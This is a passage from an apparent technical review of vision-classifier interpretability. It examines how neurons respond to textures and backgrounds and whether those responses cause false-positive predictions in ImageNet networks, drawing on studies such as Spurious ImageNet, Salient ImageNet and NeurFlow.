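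In that example, the top images show the object, and the confusing texture lies further down the ranking. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's influence lies there. They switched off each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn, recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every ImageNet validation image, and added up the sizes of the changes. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation:

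| Images with the highest activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 images contributes about nine times as much to the neuron's measured effect as an average image does, but together they account for very little of it. The measure counts both improvements and deteriorations, so many tiny changes can add up to a large share of the total. Even so, a method that uses only 15 images misses nearly all the cases where the neuron affects the result.

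Images further down the ranking can also show something quite different from the top ones. Neuron 136 in the network's last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Its top images don't reveal this second response. Neuron 140 responds to birds at every activation level, but the kind of bird varies with the level.

The ranking of images also depends on whether the researcher uses the highest value in the activation map or the average. The two measures ranked the volleyball net and the fence in opposite orders. For a neuron in the last convolutional layer, the average is more relevant because the class scores depend on it.

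### How often a labelled neuron responds to something else

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, counted such responses directly. They took a network trained to classify scenes, labelled the 64 neurons of its last hidden layer and collected pictures from Google Images, some showing the labelled thing and some not. For each neuron they counted how many of the other pictures activated it at all, and how many did so above 20%, 40% and 60% of its highest recorded activation. The table gives some of the results in per cent:

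| Label | Neurons | Labelled thing, any activation | Other pictures, any activation | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | 62 | 83.6 | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Building | 0 | 89.0 | 72.3 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 together | 95.4 | 29.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Neuron 43 responds to nearly every picture of a central reservation, the strip between the two sides of a major road, but also to 85% of the pictures without one. A higher threshold removes most of these false responses but must also remove some correct ones. The published table gives the rate of correct responses only at the lowest threshold. Requiring several neurons to respond at once works better. Neuron 22 alone responds to 54.9% of the pictures without a skyscraper, while all three neurons in the group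 respond to 29.1%.

The 12.4% for "buffet" is the share of pictures without a buffet that activate the neuron above the 20% mark. Dalal and colleagues call these percentages error margins and mistakenly describe the 12.4% as the largest share of the neuron's detections that would be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 pictures showed a buffet, at most 84 of those 100 would activate the neuron above the 20% mark, along with about 1,225 of the other 9,900. At least about 94% of the detections would then be wrong.

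The margins also vary between collections of photographs. In a second collection, 25.8% of the photographs without a buffet exceeded the 20% mark, twice the original rate, while the rate for the "building" neurons fell.

The labels in this study are objects and places, so the results do not give an error rate for texture neurons. A texture version of the study would count how many pictures without a net activate a "net" neuron, and how many of those show another kind of mesh.

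### Polysemantic neurons

Neuron 136 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, including skiing and dogs. A single label can describe only one of them. Zaigrajew and colleagues list this as a limitation of LINE, whose search may follow one feature and miss the others. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, which for neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The sum is meant to predict the neuron's activation on all images, so it can include concepts that appear only at moderate strength.

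A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated patterns, can look much like a texture neuron. If nets, fences and spider webs all activate a neuron, it may respond to the mesh they share, or it may have learned three separate patterns. Testing it on pictures of other mesh objects, such as a sieve or a wire basket, would help to tell which. Both kinds of neuron can raise the score of a wrong class, but only a texture neuron does so because of a shared texture. If neuron 136 is polysemantic, a picture of a dog might activate it and raise the score of "ski" without looking like snow.

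Neurons can usefully be labelled one at a time because single neurons are more likely to match recognisable features than arbitrary combinations of neurons are, even though many match no concept well. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 neurons of one AlexNet layer with random mixtures of them, which carry exactly the same information. The number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%.

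### Synthetic images and misleading locations

Researchers can also use feature visualisation, in which a program starts with a random image and changes it step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The result is often a pattern of fur, scales or mesh, which can make the neuron look like a texture neuron.

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a network processes feature visualisations as it processes photographs. They visualised neurons in the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each neuron represents one class, and compared how each class's visualisation and photographs activated earlier layers. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 on average, and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activity caused by a crocodile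 visualisation was no more similar to that caused by a crocodile photograph than the activity caused by a pizza photograph was.

The experiment covered only visualisations of last-layer neurons, so the mismatch could be smaller for neurons in early layers. But Geirhos and colleagues found 156 channels in ResNet-50 that no ImageNet training image activates, and visualisations of these channels show patterns as rich as those of other channels. So a visualisation full of mesh doesn't prove that the neuron ever responds to mesh in a photograph.

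Gale and colleagues asked people to judge such images. Fewer than 5% of the neurons in two AlexNet layers had images in which at least 80% of participants saw a common object, animal or place. The instructions told participants to answer "no" if the images shared only a texture, shape or colour, so a neuron whose images clearly had just a texture in common would count as a failure.

Activation maps of real photographs can mislead too, because the place where a neuron is most active may not contain what activates it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied this in a CLIP vision transformer in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. Instead of neurons, they examined features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set.

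One feature, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. A method called Causal Feature Explanation, which works backwards through the network to estimate how much each patch of the image contributed to the activation, traced it to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. In a test of the method that started from a blank image, adding patches in order of estimated contribution restored the feature's activation much faster than adding them in order of activation.

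Han and colleagues inspected 100 features in each layer and found few such mismatches in early layers but about 14 in layer 22. They judged the mismatches by eye, so the count is approximate. Attention makes transformers especially prone to this problem, but a late neuron in a convolutional network could also be most active on a net and still depend on the players beside it.

### A test with matched textures

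These methods can be combined into a test of whether a neuron responds to a texture as it does to an object. The test needs pictures of the object, pictures of a matching texture without the object, and controls that differ from the texture pictures only in lacking the texture. The response ratio compares a set of pictures with the object pictures, after subtracting the neuron's response to the controls:

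response ratio = (average for the set − average for controls) / (average for object pictures − average for controls)

The numbers in this table are invented and illustrate the calculation for a neuron with the label "volleyball net":

| Pictures | Average pooled activation | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Volleyball nets | 1.10 | 1 |
| Fences, sieves and window screens | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Striped and woven surfaces | 0.30 | 0.11 |
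| Balls and players without a net | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| The mesh pictures with the mesh edited out (controls) | 0.20 | 0 |

For the mesh pictures, the ratio is (0.80 − 0.20) / (1.10 − 0.20), or 0.67, so this neuron responds to mesh without a net about two thirds as strongly as to the net itself. The low ratio for stripes and weaving shows that the neuron doesn't respond strongly to every repeated pattern, and the low ratio for balls and players shows that the rest of the volleyball scene contributes little by itself. "Mesh" would therefore be a better label for the neuron than "volleyball net".

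The mesh should cover about as much of each picture as the nets do, because a difference in area alone can change the result, as it did with the fence behind the dog. The edited images also need checking. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove labelled objects from photographs, and in some cases the object remained or the generator left artefacts that could affect the neuron.

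People should sort the pictures without seeing the activations, and none of the pictures should come from the set that first suggested the label. If a researcher picks pictures of fences because they excite the neuron, that choice alone will make the ratio high.

The individual activations matter as well as the average. A ratio of 0.67 could mean that every mesh picture activates the neuron two thirds as strongly as a net does, or that two thirds of the pictures activate it as strongly as a net does and the rest not at all, perhaps because the neuron responds to square openings but not to hexagonal ones.

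## Backgrounds that trigger a class when its object is absent

A network that relies on the net's mesh to recognize a volleyball is using the surroundings rather than the object, even when its answer is correct. Several groups have collected or generated pictures of an object's usual surroundings without the object, and classifiers often predicted the object's class anyway. These experiments are the most direct evidence that a background can cause a false positive, but the trigger is often another object or a whole scene, and only sometimes a texture.

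### Core and spurious features

Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual feature core for a class if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. Fingers, for example, are a spurious feature of the class "band aid". Singla and Feizi had first described a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the object's name. Because a dog is still called a dog when its legs are hidden, crowd workers given that description marked limbs as spurious for dogs.

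*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes correlated, spurious and harmful features. A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but also appears without it. It is spurious if the classifier also uses it as evidence for the class. It is harmful if it alone is enough to cause a false positive, where the classifier predicts the class when the object is absent. "Harmful" here means the same as "sufficient" in the earlier discussion of texture.

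Harmful features cause two kinds of error. In the first, the classifier assigns a class to pictures that don't belong to any similar class, such as labeling an empty bird feeder "hummingbird". This barely affects ordinary test accuracy because few test photographs show an empty feeder. In the second, two classes share a feature that is more common in one of them. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels some fountains "fireboat".

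### Learned co-occurrence and mistaken resemblance

A feeder raises the "hummingbird" score through learned co-occurrence, because feeders appear in many training photographs of hummingbirds. A wire fence could raise the "volleyball" score even if no volleyball photograph in the training set showed a fence, because it looks like a net. This requires both co-occurrence and mistaken resemblance, since the network must first learn that nets accompany volleyballs and then respond to a fence as it does to a net.

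A network may label a picture of a wire fence "volleyball" because the fence resembles a net, or because fences often appeared with volleyball in the training photographs. Suppose that 600 of 1,300 volleyball training photographs show a net and two show a wire fence. Resemblance is then the likely cause. If 600 of the photographs showed games in fenced yards, the cause would probably be co-occurrence. Since the wrong label is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires examining the training photographs or training a new network without the suspected combination.

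Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, drew a related distinction between spurious correlations and confusions of similar classes when they sorted the errors of 962 networks. They attribute an error to a spurious correlation if the predicted class is not in the picture but often appears together with a class that is. One example is the prediction "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains, where the trigger is an object in a scene. They count an error as a confusion of similar classes if both classes belong to the same one of 161 groups that an untrained person could mix up, such as the cornet and the French horn. For the most accurate networks, spurious correlations explain up to 15% of the errors on man-made objects.

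Neither category covers a texture shared by objects that otherwise look different. Dogs and volleyballs don't look alike and seldom appear together, so if a model labeled a dog behind a fence "volleyball", the method would probably leave the error unexplained. The categories come from *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), an expert review of ImageNet mistakes. The review also defines over-reliance on context by cues that correlate with the predicted class.

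*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each mechanism. Its method searches for descriptions much as LINE does, but scores the generated pictures by the classifier's probability for a class instead of a neuron's activation. Straight edges on unrelated objects raised the probability of "horizontal bar", an example of resemblance, though to a simple shape and not to a texture. Typing scenes raised the probability of "space bar", an example of co-occurrence with a whole scene. But a typing scene usually includes a keyboard, so the space bar may well have been in the picture. The method uses no training photographs, so it cannot confirm either explanation.

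*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case of resemblance through texture. A ResNet-50 used the same mop-like feature to recognise both mops and Komondors, which are dogs with white, corded coats. Komondors and mops share this feature because they look alike, whether or not they appear together. Dreyer and colleagues do not report how many Komondors the network classified as mops.

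### Accuracy from the background alone

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much a network can learn from backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and fish. They isolated each background by removing the rectangle that annotators had drawn around the object and filling the gap with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. They isolated each object by tracing its outline with a program called GrabCut, then pasted it onto black or onto another photograph's background.

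Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The filled rectangle may have helped a little, because its size reveals the size of the object. A network trained on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, apparently by using this clue.

Networks trained on complete photographs from the nine classes correctly classified 42% to 46% of the background-only pictures, but networks trained on all of ImageNet correctly classified 12% to 21%. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet networks relied less on backgrounds. Finer classes and more training images each made little difference. Some of the gap in this test may arise because a network with 1,000 classes can label an empty lake "lakeside", which is not one of the nine classes.

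ImageNet-trained networks were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when objects were pasted onto a background from a random class than onto one from their own class. Both kinds of image contain the same cutting and pasting artefacts, so the difference comes from the background. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the available backgrounds made a network name the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because each object was tested on many backgrounds. The most misleading insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52% of objects from other classes.

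Unaltered photographs misled the network much less often. Xiao and colleagues looked for pictures that met three conditions:

- The network misclassified the complete photograph.
- It classified the object correctly on a random background.
- It gave the background alone the same wrong class as the complete photograph.

About 3% of the predictions met all three. This network, trained on the smaller set of nine-class photographs, classified about 86% correctly, so misleading backgrounds account for roughly a fifth of its errors. In ordinary photographs, the background helps far more often than it misleads. For about 35% of the photographs, the network was right on the full picture but wrong once the object had a random background.

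The trigger in all these tests is a whole scene, which can include other objects as well as textures such as grass. The pasted backgrounds come from photographs of the class that the network wrongly predicts, so those errors come mostly from learned co-occurrence. The 3% could also include errors caused by resemblance, because nobody checked which backgrounds were common in the training photographs.

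### Which neurons respond to the surroundings

Singla and Feizi looked for spurious features in single neurons. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the neurons of such "robust" networks are easier to interpret. For each class c, they ranked the neurons in the last layer before the class scores by their average contribution:

importance(c,k) = w(c,k) · ā(k)

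Here w(c,k) is the same weight as in the class score, and ā(k) is neuron k's average pooled activation over the training photographs that the network assigned to the class. A neuron that responds strongly but has a small weight therefore ranks low. They kept the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 class–neuron pairs.

Five crowd workers judged each pair. They saw the five photographs from the predicted class that most activated the neuron, heat maps of where it responded, and versions of the photographs altered to activate it further. The workers decided whether the highlighted feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose one of the last two, the feature counted as spurious.

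Singla and Feizi found 160 spurious features in 93 classes, or 14% of the class-feature pairs they examined. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. The 14% is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole, because they chose the classes with the highest and lowest accuracies.

Some of the features are close to textures. Neuron 925 is spurious for black swans, red-breasted mergansers, American coots and hippopotamuses. All four live in or near water, so the neuron probably responds to the water's surface. Another neuron's heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered pictures indicated that the neuron responded to the wires. This is much like the fence in front of the dog, but if the training photographs often show cougars behind wire, the association is due to co-occurrence.

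Singla and Feizi tested whether five photographs were enough. For each neuron, they ranked the class's training photographs by activation, took the top 65 (about 5% of the class), and showed new workers the first five and last five of these. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers thought that the heat maps highlighted the same thing in both groups, so the judgements hold for many more photographs than the workers had first seen. But the test covered only strong activations within one class, and not pictures of other classes, where false positives occur.

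They also added noise to the highlighted regions to test how much an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on them. Noise on the fingers lowered its accuracy for "band aid" by 41.5 percentage points, and noise on the keys lowered it for "space bar" by 46.2. Fingers are objects, while rows of keys are objects that also form a grid-like texture. For "drake", noise on spurious regions such as water, a texture, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. These losses show that the network has trouble recognising a drake without the usual water, but not that it answers "drake" for water alone.

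### Neural PCA

A feature that appears in only some of a class's photographs can have a low average contribution, even if it has a large effect in those photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore examined how the contributions vary within a class, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most.

For one class c, the method works as follows:

1. For every training photograph of the class, multiply each neuron's pooled activation by its weight for the class. With 2,048 neurons, this gives a list of 2,048 contributions, which add up to the class score without the bias.
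2. Subtract the average list for the class.
3. Find the principal components of the resulting lists. Each component v(l) is a direction that combines many neurons, and all the components are at right angles to each other.
4. Calculate how much each component adds to the score of a picture x.

If d(x) is the picture's list after step 2, the amount is:

α(l,x) = (sum of the entries of v(l)) × (v(l) · d(x))

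The class score is then the sum of all α(l,x) plus a constant that is the same for every picture.

In an example with invented numbers, a network has two neurons. A photograph's contributions exceed the class average by 1.4 for the first neuron and 0.2 for the second, so d = (1.4, 0.2). The components are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

| Component | Sum of entries | v · d | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
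| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Together the components add 1.6, which is the amount by which the two neurons exceed their averages, because PCA only divides the same evidence differently. The photograph lies equally far along both components, but the first adds seven times as much to the class score.

Neuhaus and colleagues applied this method to a robust ResNet-50 and all 1,000 classes. For each of the 128 components with the most variation in a class, they started from a grey image and changed it to increase the component's contribution. For each class, they kept the ten components whose images received the highest probability for that class. A researcher then looked at each component's image, the five training photographs with the largest contributions, and heat maps. A component counted as spurious only if all three mainly showed something other than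 the class object.

The labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and identified 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and removed the disputed ones, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The second component for "hummingbird" responds to feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues documented this co-occurrence, finding a feeder in 15% of the class's training photographs and part of one in another 15%.

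### Photographs with the feature but not the object

Synthetic images can mislead, so Neuhaus and colleagues also looked for real photographs that show the feature without the object. They ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages by each component's contribution. Their test set, Spurious ImageNet, contains 75 photographs for each of 100 features, one feature per class. For each photograph, two people had to agree that it showed the feature but not the class object, and at least two of four networks had to predict the class.

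The table lists some of the features. Its last column is based on the earlier definition of texture, because Neuhaus and colleagues did not test whether the features survive shuffling.

| Class named | What the photographs show instead | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeders or red flowers | Objects |
| Flagpole | US flags | Object, with a striped texture |
| Fireboat | Water jets | Object, with the texture of spray |
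| Freight car | Graffiti | Texture, or a set of painted shapes |
| Koala | Eucalyptus and other plants | Mainly texture |
| Quill | Handwriting | Texture |
| Gondola | Houses on a canal | Scene |
| Bookshop | Shop fronts | Scene |
| Puck | Ice hockey players and the edge of the rink | Scene |

Background features can also outweigh another ImageNet object in the picture. Four networks labeled bees on a feeder as "hummingbird" and a grasshopper among leaves as "koala". The fireboat's water jet remains a standard test case, most recently in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026).

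False-positive rates for individual classes can be very high. Neuhaus and colleagues report that all the "puck" photographs in the set were misclassified as "puck". ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, labeled 71% or 76% of the handwriting photographs "quill" (the paper gives both figures). These rates are high partly because every photograph in the set had already misled two networks, so the "quill" figures don't estimate how often handwriting in general leads to that label.

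Neuhaus and colleagues avoided this selection in one check by collecting ten photographs each of feeders, canal buildings and US flags without using any network to choose them. The robust ResNet-50 classified six of the feeder photographs as "hummingbird", eight of the canal buildings as "gondola" and seven of the flags as "flagpole", or 21 of 30. This is good evidence that the three features are sufficient on their own to trigger these classes, but the sample is small, the features were already known to be harmful, and this network classifies only 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly.

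Neuhaus and colleagues compare networks by their AUC for each class, which is the chance that a real photograph of the object receives a higher probability for the class than a photograph showing only the spurious feature. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages 0.85 over the 100 classes. The measure can hide false positives because it ignores which class gets the highest probability. If every real quill received a probability of 0.99 for "quill" and every page of handwriting 0.80, the AUC would be a perfect 1, even though the network would label every page "quill". ConvNeXt-L's AUC for "quill" was 0.93.

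The puck result probably arises because a puck is tiny in most photographs of ice hockey and sometimes invisible. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude from this that the network never learned what a puck looks like. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports something similar for ping-pong, tennis and rugby balls, which are often too small to detect, so the networks infer the class from the rest of the scene. A volleyball is larger, but the same could happen in photographs taken from the stands.

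Spurious ImageNet is much better evidence for co-occurrence than for resemblance. The labellers chose features they had seen in the class's training photographs, then kept test pictures that showed the same feature. They had a "trash" label for pictures too different from the feature, so a fence that a network mistook for a net could have been given that label. The red flowers are a partial exception, because they turned up in a search for feeders, and hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers. But flowers also accompany real hummingbirds, so both mechanisms may be involved.

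### Single neurons and combinations of neurons

The feeder component combines many neurons, so a single neuron may not have revealed it. Neuhaus and colleagues compared the top five components with the top five neurons from Singla and Feizi's method on the same robust network. None of the five neurons for "hummingbird" picked out the feeder. Singla and Feizi's method had also reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "koala", "freight car" and "quill".

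The top neurons often duplicate each other. For "badger", three of the five neurons had the same five top photographs. For "groom", four neurons responded to much the same thing, but workers had judged three of them spurious and one core. The PCA components for "groom" instead picked out the bride (a person), the ceiling and lights (part of a scene), and the trees and bushes (mostly texture). For "English foxhound", a breed of dog, two components responded to a white fence, while the neurons' heat maps lay mainly on the dog. The fence is a repeated pattern, but Neuhaus and colleagues do not report whether a fence without a dog makes the network predict "English foxhound".

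The single-neuron method still found more features overall, with 630 across 357 classes in a search of all of ImageNet. It accepted features by majority vote and included some that were not harmful, so the totals are not directly comparable.

The comparison shows that the most important neurons for a class are a poor guide to its harmful features, but it doesn't rule out a single neuron that responds to feeders. Suppose one neuron adds 2.0 to the "hummingbird" score whenever a feeder is visible, which is in 15% of the photographs, and another adds 0.5 for wings in every photograph. Their averages are 0.3 and 0.5, so the feeder neuron ranks lower and may miss the top five. Attributing a false positive to one neuron needs a separate test, such as switching the neuron off or, for a component, applying SpuFix, a correction built by Neuhaus and colleagues.

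### Palm trees, carts and the class "ox"

Dreyer and colleagues returned to single neurons with SemanticLens, a method that searches for neurons by meaning. It collects the image patches that activate a neuron most and uses a version of CLIP to measure how well they match a text such as "palm tree". Another method estimates how much each neuron contributed to a prediction, so an auditor can see whether the important neurons respond to parts of the object or to something else.

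An audit of the class "ox" in a well-trained ResNet-50 found that some of the important neurons matched valid features, such as curved horns and short, rough fur. Others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people, who often appear with oxen in the training photographs, for example ploughing a field. Another neuron responded to watermarks. Apart from the watermarks, these triggers are objects or people, and the network learned all of them because they co-occurred with oxen. The neuron labels may not be exact, because the paper assigns neuron 179 in the same layer both to Indian people and to long fur on grass. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or the neuron responds to both.

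To test the effect on predictions, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures without an ox that contained a person, a cart or palm trees. Pictures with only one of these features were easy to tell from real oxen by their "ox" score, with an AUC above 0.98. Combining all three raised the scores and lowered the AUC to 0.91. In more than half of the combined pictures, "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring classes, though a false positive would require it to rank first. The result suggests that several spurious features, each too weak to matter much alone, can together bring a class close to being predicted.

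Dreyer and colleagues checked 26 other classes and found that each had important neurons that respond to spurious or background features. For "screwdriver" the feature was a child, for "steel drum" a Black person, and for "shovel" snow, which is mainly a texture. Hendrycks and colleagues had already noticed the link between snow and shovels in ImageNet-A.

### An automatic search for what a classifier relies on

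All these audits needed people to inspect neurons or list suspected attributes. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) automates this work with a language model that can run its own experiments. The agent proposes an attribute, generates or edits pictures to test it, and reads the classifier's scores. It then predicts which new pictures will score high or low. If the predictions fail, it revises its explanation and starts again, usually finishing after two to four rounds.

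The agent found that CLIP scores teachers higher in classrooms and scientists higher in traditional laboratories. Both settings are whole scenes. YOLOv8, a program that locates objects in street photographs, scores pedestrians higher at crosswalks. A crosswalk is an object, but its stripes are also a texture, and the study does not separate the two.

These results show that a classifier relies on the background, but not that the background causes false positives, because the self-test pictures always include the target. The agent compares a teacher in a classroom with a teacher elsewhere, but not with an empty classroom. Li and colleagues also tested the agent on 130 artificial classifiers with known dependencies, but nearly all of these return a low random score whenever the object is missing, so a background alone could never trigger them.

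The agent may also stop too early when a classifier has more than one trigger. It found both attributes for four of five artificial classifiers that needed the two together, but for only one of five that needed just one or the other. The "hummingbird" class is like the second group, because either a feeder or red flowers can be enough to trigger it.

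## Whether the neurons cause the false predictions

A background can trigger a class whose object is absent, and some neurons respond to textures that occur in backgrounds. These two facts do not show that the neurons cause the false predictions, because a neuron can respond to a fence while others decide the answer. The causal argument needs five premises:

1. The false positives of a class share a texture.
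2. Certain neurons respond to that texture even when the object is absent.
3. Those responses raise the class's score.
4. Switching those neurons off removes the false predictions, spares the correct ones, and does more than switching off random neurons.
5. Such cases are numerous enough to account for the class's excess predictions.

Researchers have mostly tested these premises separately, on different networks and classes. The last premise is easy to overlook. If mesh neurons cause three false "volleyball" predictions and the class has 30 excess predictions, the neurons account for at most a tenth of the excess.

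### A texture shared by the false positives

Finding what a class's false positives have in common requires grouping images by the network's prediction instead of by their label. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, did this for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet's training images. They described each image by the activations of neurons in a second, robust ResNet-50. For each class, they then fitted a small decision tree to separate wrong predictions from right ones. Each split in the tree divides the images by whether a neuron's activation is above or below some value.

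One of their examples is the Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed. Of the images the network assigned to this class, 20.9% were false positives. The rate was 31.8% among those that barely activated a neuron for dog collars, and this group contained 45.6% of the class's false positives. These figures imply that the group made up about 30% of the assigned images and that the error rate among the rest was about 16%. Many of the false positives therefore lack a collar. The texture explanation requires the opposite pattern, with errors more common among images that strongly activate the neuron.

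For most classes, no single neuron clearly marked the false positives. Singla and colleagues looked for groups of images that contained over 20% of a class's errors and had an error rate more than ten percentage points above the class average. With one split, they found such a group for only 21.1% of classes when grouping images by predicted label, compared with 59.6% when grouping by true label. With up to three successive splits, the figures were 64.9% and 90.0%. The neurons belong to a different network from the one tested, so the method could miss a texture that only the tested network responds to. Still, the result makes it doubtful that, for most classes, a single shared texture causes the false positives.

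Even an obvious shared feature may fail to explain false predictions when checked with a simple count. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, Wang (2026) trained a detector, a network that draws and labels boxes around objects, to find six grape diseases. Wang ran it on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato plants, where any grape disease it reported was a false positive. The detector drew 12,221 boxes and labelled 65.7% of them "mosaic virus disease", although only 4.9% of the training boxes had that label. Annotators had mostly drawn the boxes for this disease around whole leaves, so Wang first suspected that any large green region triggered the label.

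The counts did not support this explanation, because false positives did not increase steadily with the amount of green. The detector reported the disease in 6.5% of photographs whose largest green region filled less than 5% of the frame, about 52% of those where it filled 30% to 70%, and 30.4% of those where it filled more. The overall correlation was close to zero, and Wang withdrew the explanation. Some greenery may well matter, since a correlation is a poor summary of rates that rise and then fall, but Wang could not identify what the detector responded to.

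### How NeurFlow finds neurons behind a class

The most direct attempt to link false positives to neurons comes from Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*. Their method starts from a class's score and works backwards through the network:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class and cut them into patches of several sizes, about 2,500 in total.
2. Take a target neuron, at first the output for the class itself, and find the 50 patches that activate it most.
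3. Estimate how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes to the target on those patches, and keep the 16 with the largest contributions, whether positive or negative.
4. Treat each of those 16 as a new target and repeat, layer by layer.
5. Sort each chosen neuron's top patches into clusters of similar patches, then put neurons with similar clusters into one group.

Because of the last step, a polysemantic neuron can belong to several groups. If its top patches include both petals and bees, it joins other petal neurons in one group and other bee neurons in another.

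The estimate in step 3 uses a technique called integrated gradients:

importance = Σ x · (1/N) Σₙ ∂y(n·x/N)/∂x

Here x is the contributing neuron's activation at one position, y is the target's activation, and the outer sum runs over positions and patches. The method raises x from zero to its actual value in N steps (50 in the experiments), averages the target's sensitivity to x over those steps, and multiplies the average by the actual value of x.

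Suppose a target stays at zero until x reaches 1, then rises by the same amount as x. If x is 2, the sensitivity is 0 for the first half of the steps and 1 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the importance is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Switching the neuron off would also lower the target by exactly 1. When many neurons interact, the match is only approximate. Cao and colleagues therefore switched off single neurons and measured how much the target's top patches changed. This change correlated with the importance at above 0.6 in every layer they tested.

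A group's score for a new picture measures how strongly the group responds to it. The score is the geometric mean of the neurons' activations, each divided by that neuron's highest recorded value, and normally covers the five neurons nearest the group's centre. If all five are at 0.8, the group scores 0.8, but if one of them falls to 0.001, the score drops to about 0.21, so a high score requires the neurons to respond together.

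### Responses to petals and greenery without a bee

Cao and colleagues applied NeurFlow to the class "bee" because Younghyun Kim and colleagues (2024) had concluded, in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, that ResNet-50 associates flower petals with bees. Kim and colleagues had searched image captions for common keywords, a method that can reveal a correlation but not whether the petals affect the model's prediction.

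In the last block of ResNet-50, NeurFlow found three groups of neurons. The image patches that activated them most strongly showed pink petals, green backgrounds and bees, respectively. Most of the false positives for "bee" scored high on the petal and green-background groups. This supports the second premise, but the neurons may not be responding to texture. Petals also have their own shape and colour, and a neuron that responds to a green background may respond to the texture of leaves or only to green. The published text also does not compare these scores with those of flower pictures that the network classified correctly. If such pictures activate the two groups just as strongly, the response alone does not explain the errors.

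Wong and colleagues tested whether people could see the pattern behind a neuron's response in misclassified pictures. They used their ResNet-50 with the sparse last layer of 20 to 30 neurons per class. For each picture, participants saw a feature visualisation of the most active neuron for the wrongly predicted class and another for the true class, without either class name. Participants found the pattern for the predicted class in 70.7% of the pictures, compared with 16.6% for a random neuron. They judged it a better match than the pattern for the true class in 60.1% of the pictures.

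The neurons behind these errors therefore usually respond to something people can also see. Wong and colleagues did not count how many of the patterns were textures. In one of their examples, the network had linked red tips to maracas, and that pattern is mainly one of colour.

### A fence that produces "ballplayer"

If a neuron in the last convolutional layer has a positive weight for the class, the third premise follows from how the class score is calculated.

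Wong and colleagues also tested the premise by editing pictures, and their test is the closest published case to the dog in front of the fence. People had looked at pictures from different classes that activated the same neuron and described what the pictures shared. For the class "ballplayer", one shared feature was a chainlink fence, which they judged to be part of the surroundings. When Wong and colleagues edited a fence into photographs from other classes, the prediction of the network with the sparse last layer changed to "ballplayer". Adding water changed the prediction to "snorkel".

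They report that such edits worked consistently on the sparse network but only in some cases on the original one, and they give examples but no success rate. The fence probably works because baseball fields often have fences, so it need not look like a net. Editing a picture also affects many neurons at once and may hide part of the object. The experiment therefore shows that a fence can push the network towards a sports class, but not that the inspected neuron was responsible.

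### Switching off the petal and background groups

Cao and colleagues masked each group of neurons by setting them to zero. On the false positives for "bee", this changed the probabilities drastically, and the network no longer predicted "bee". Masking random neurons changed almost nothing.

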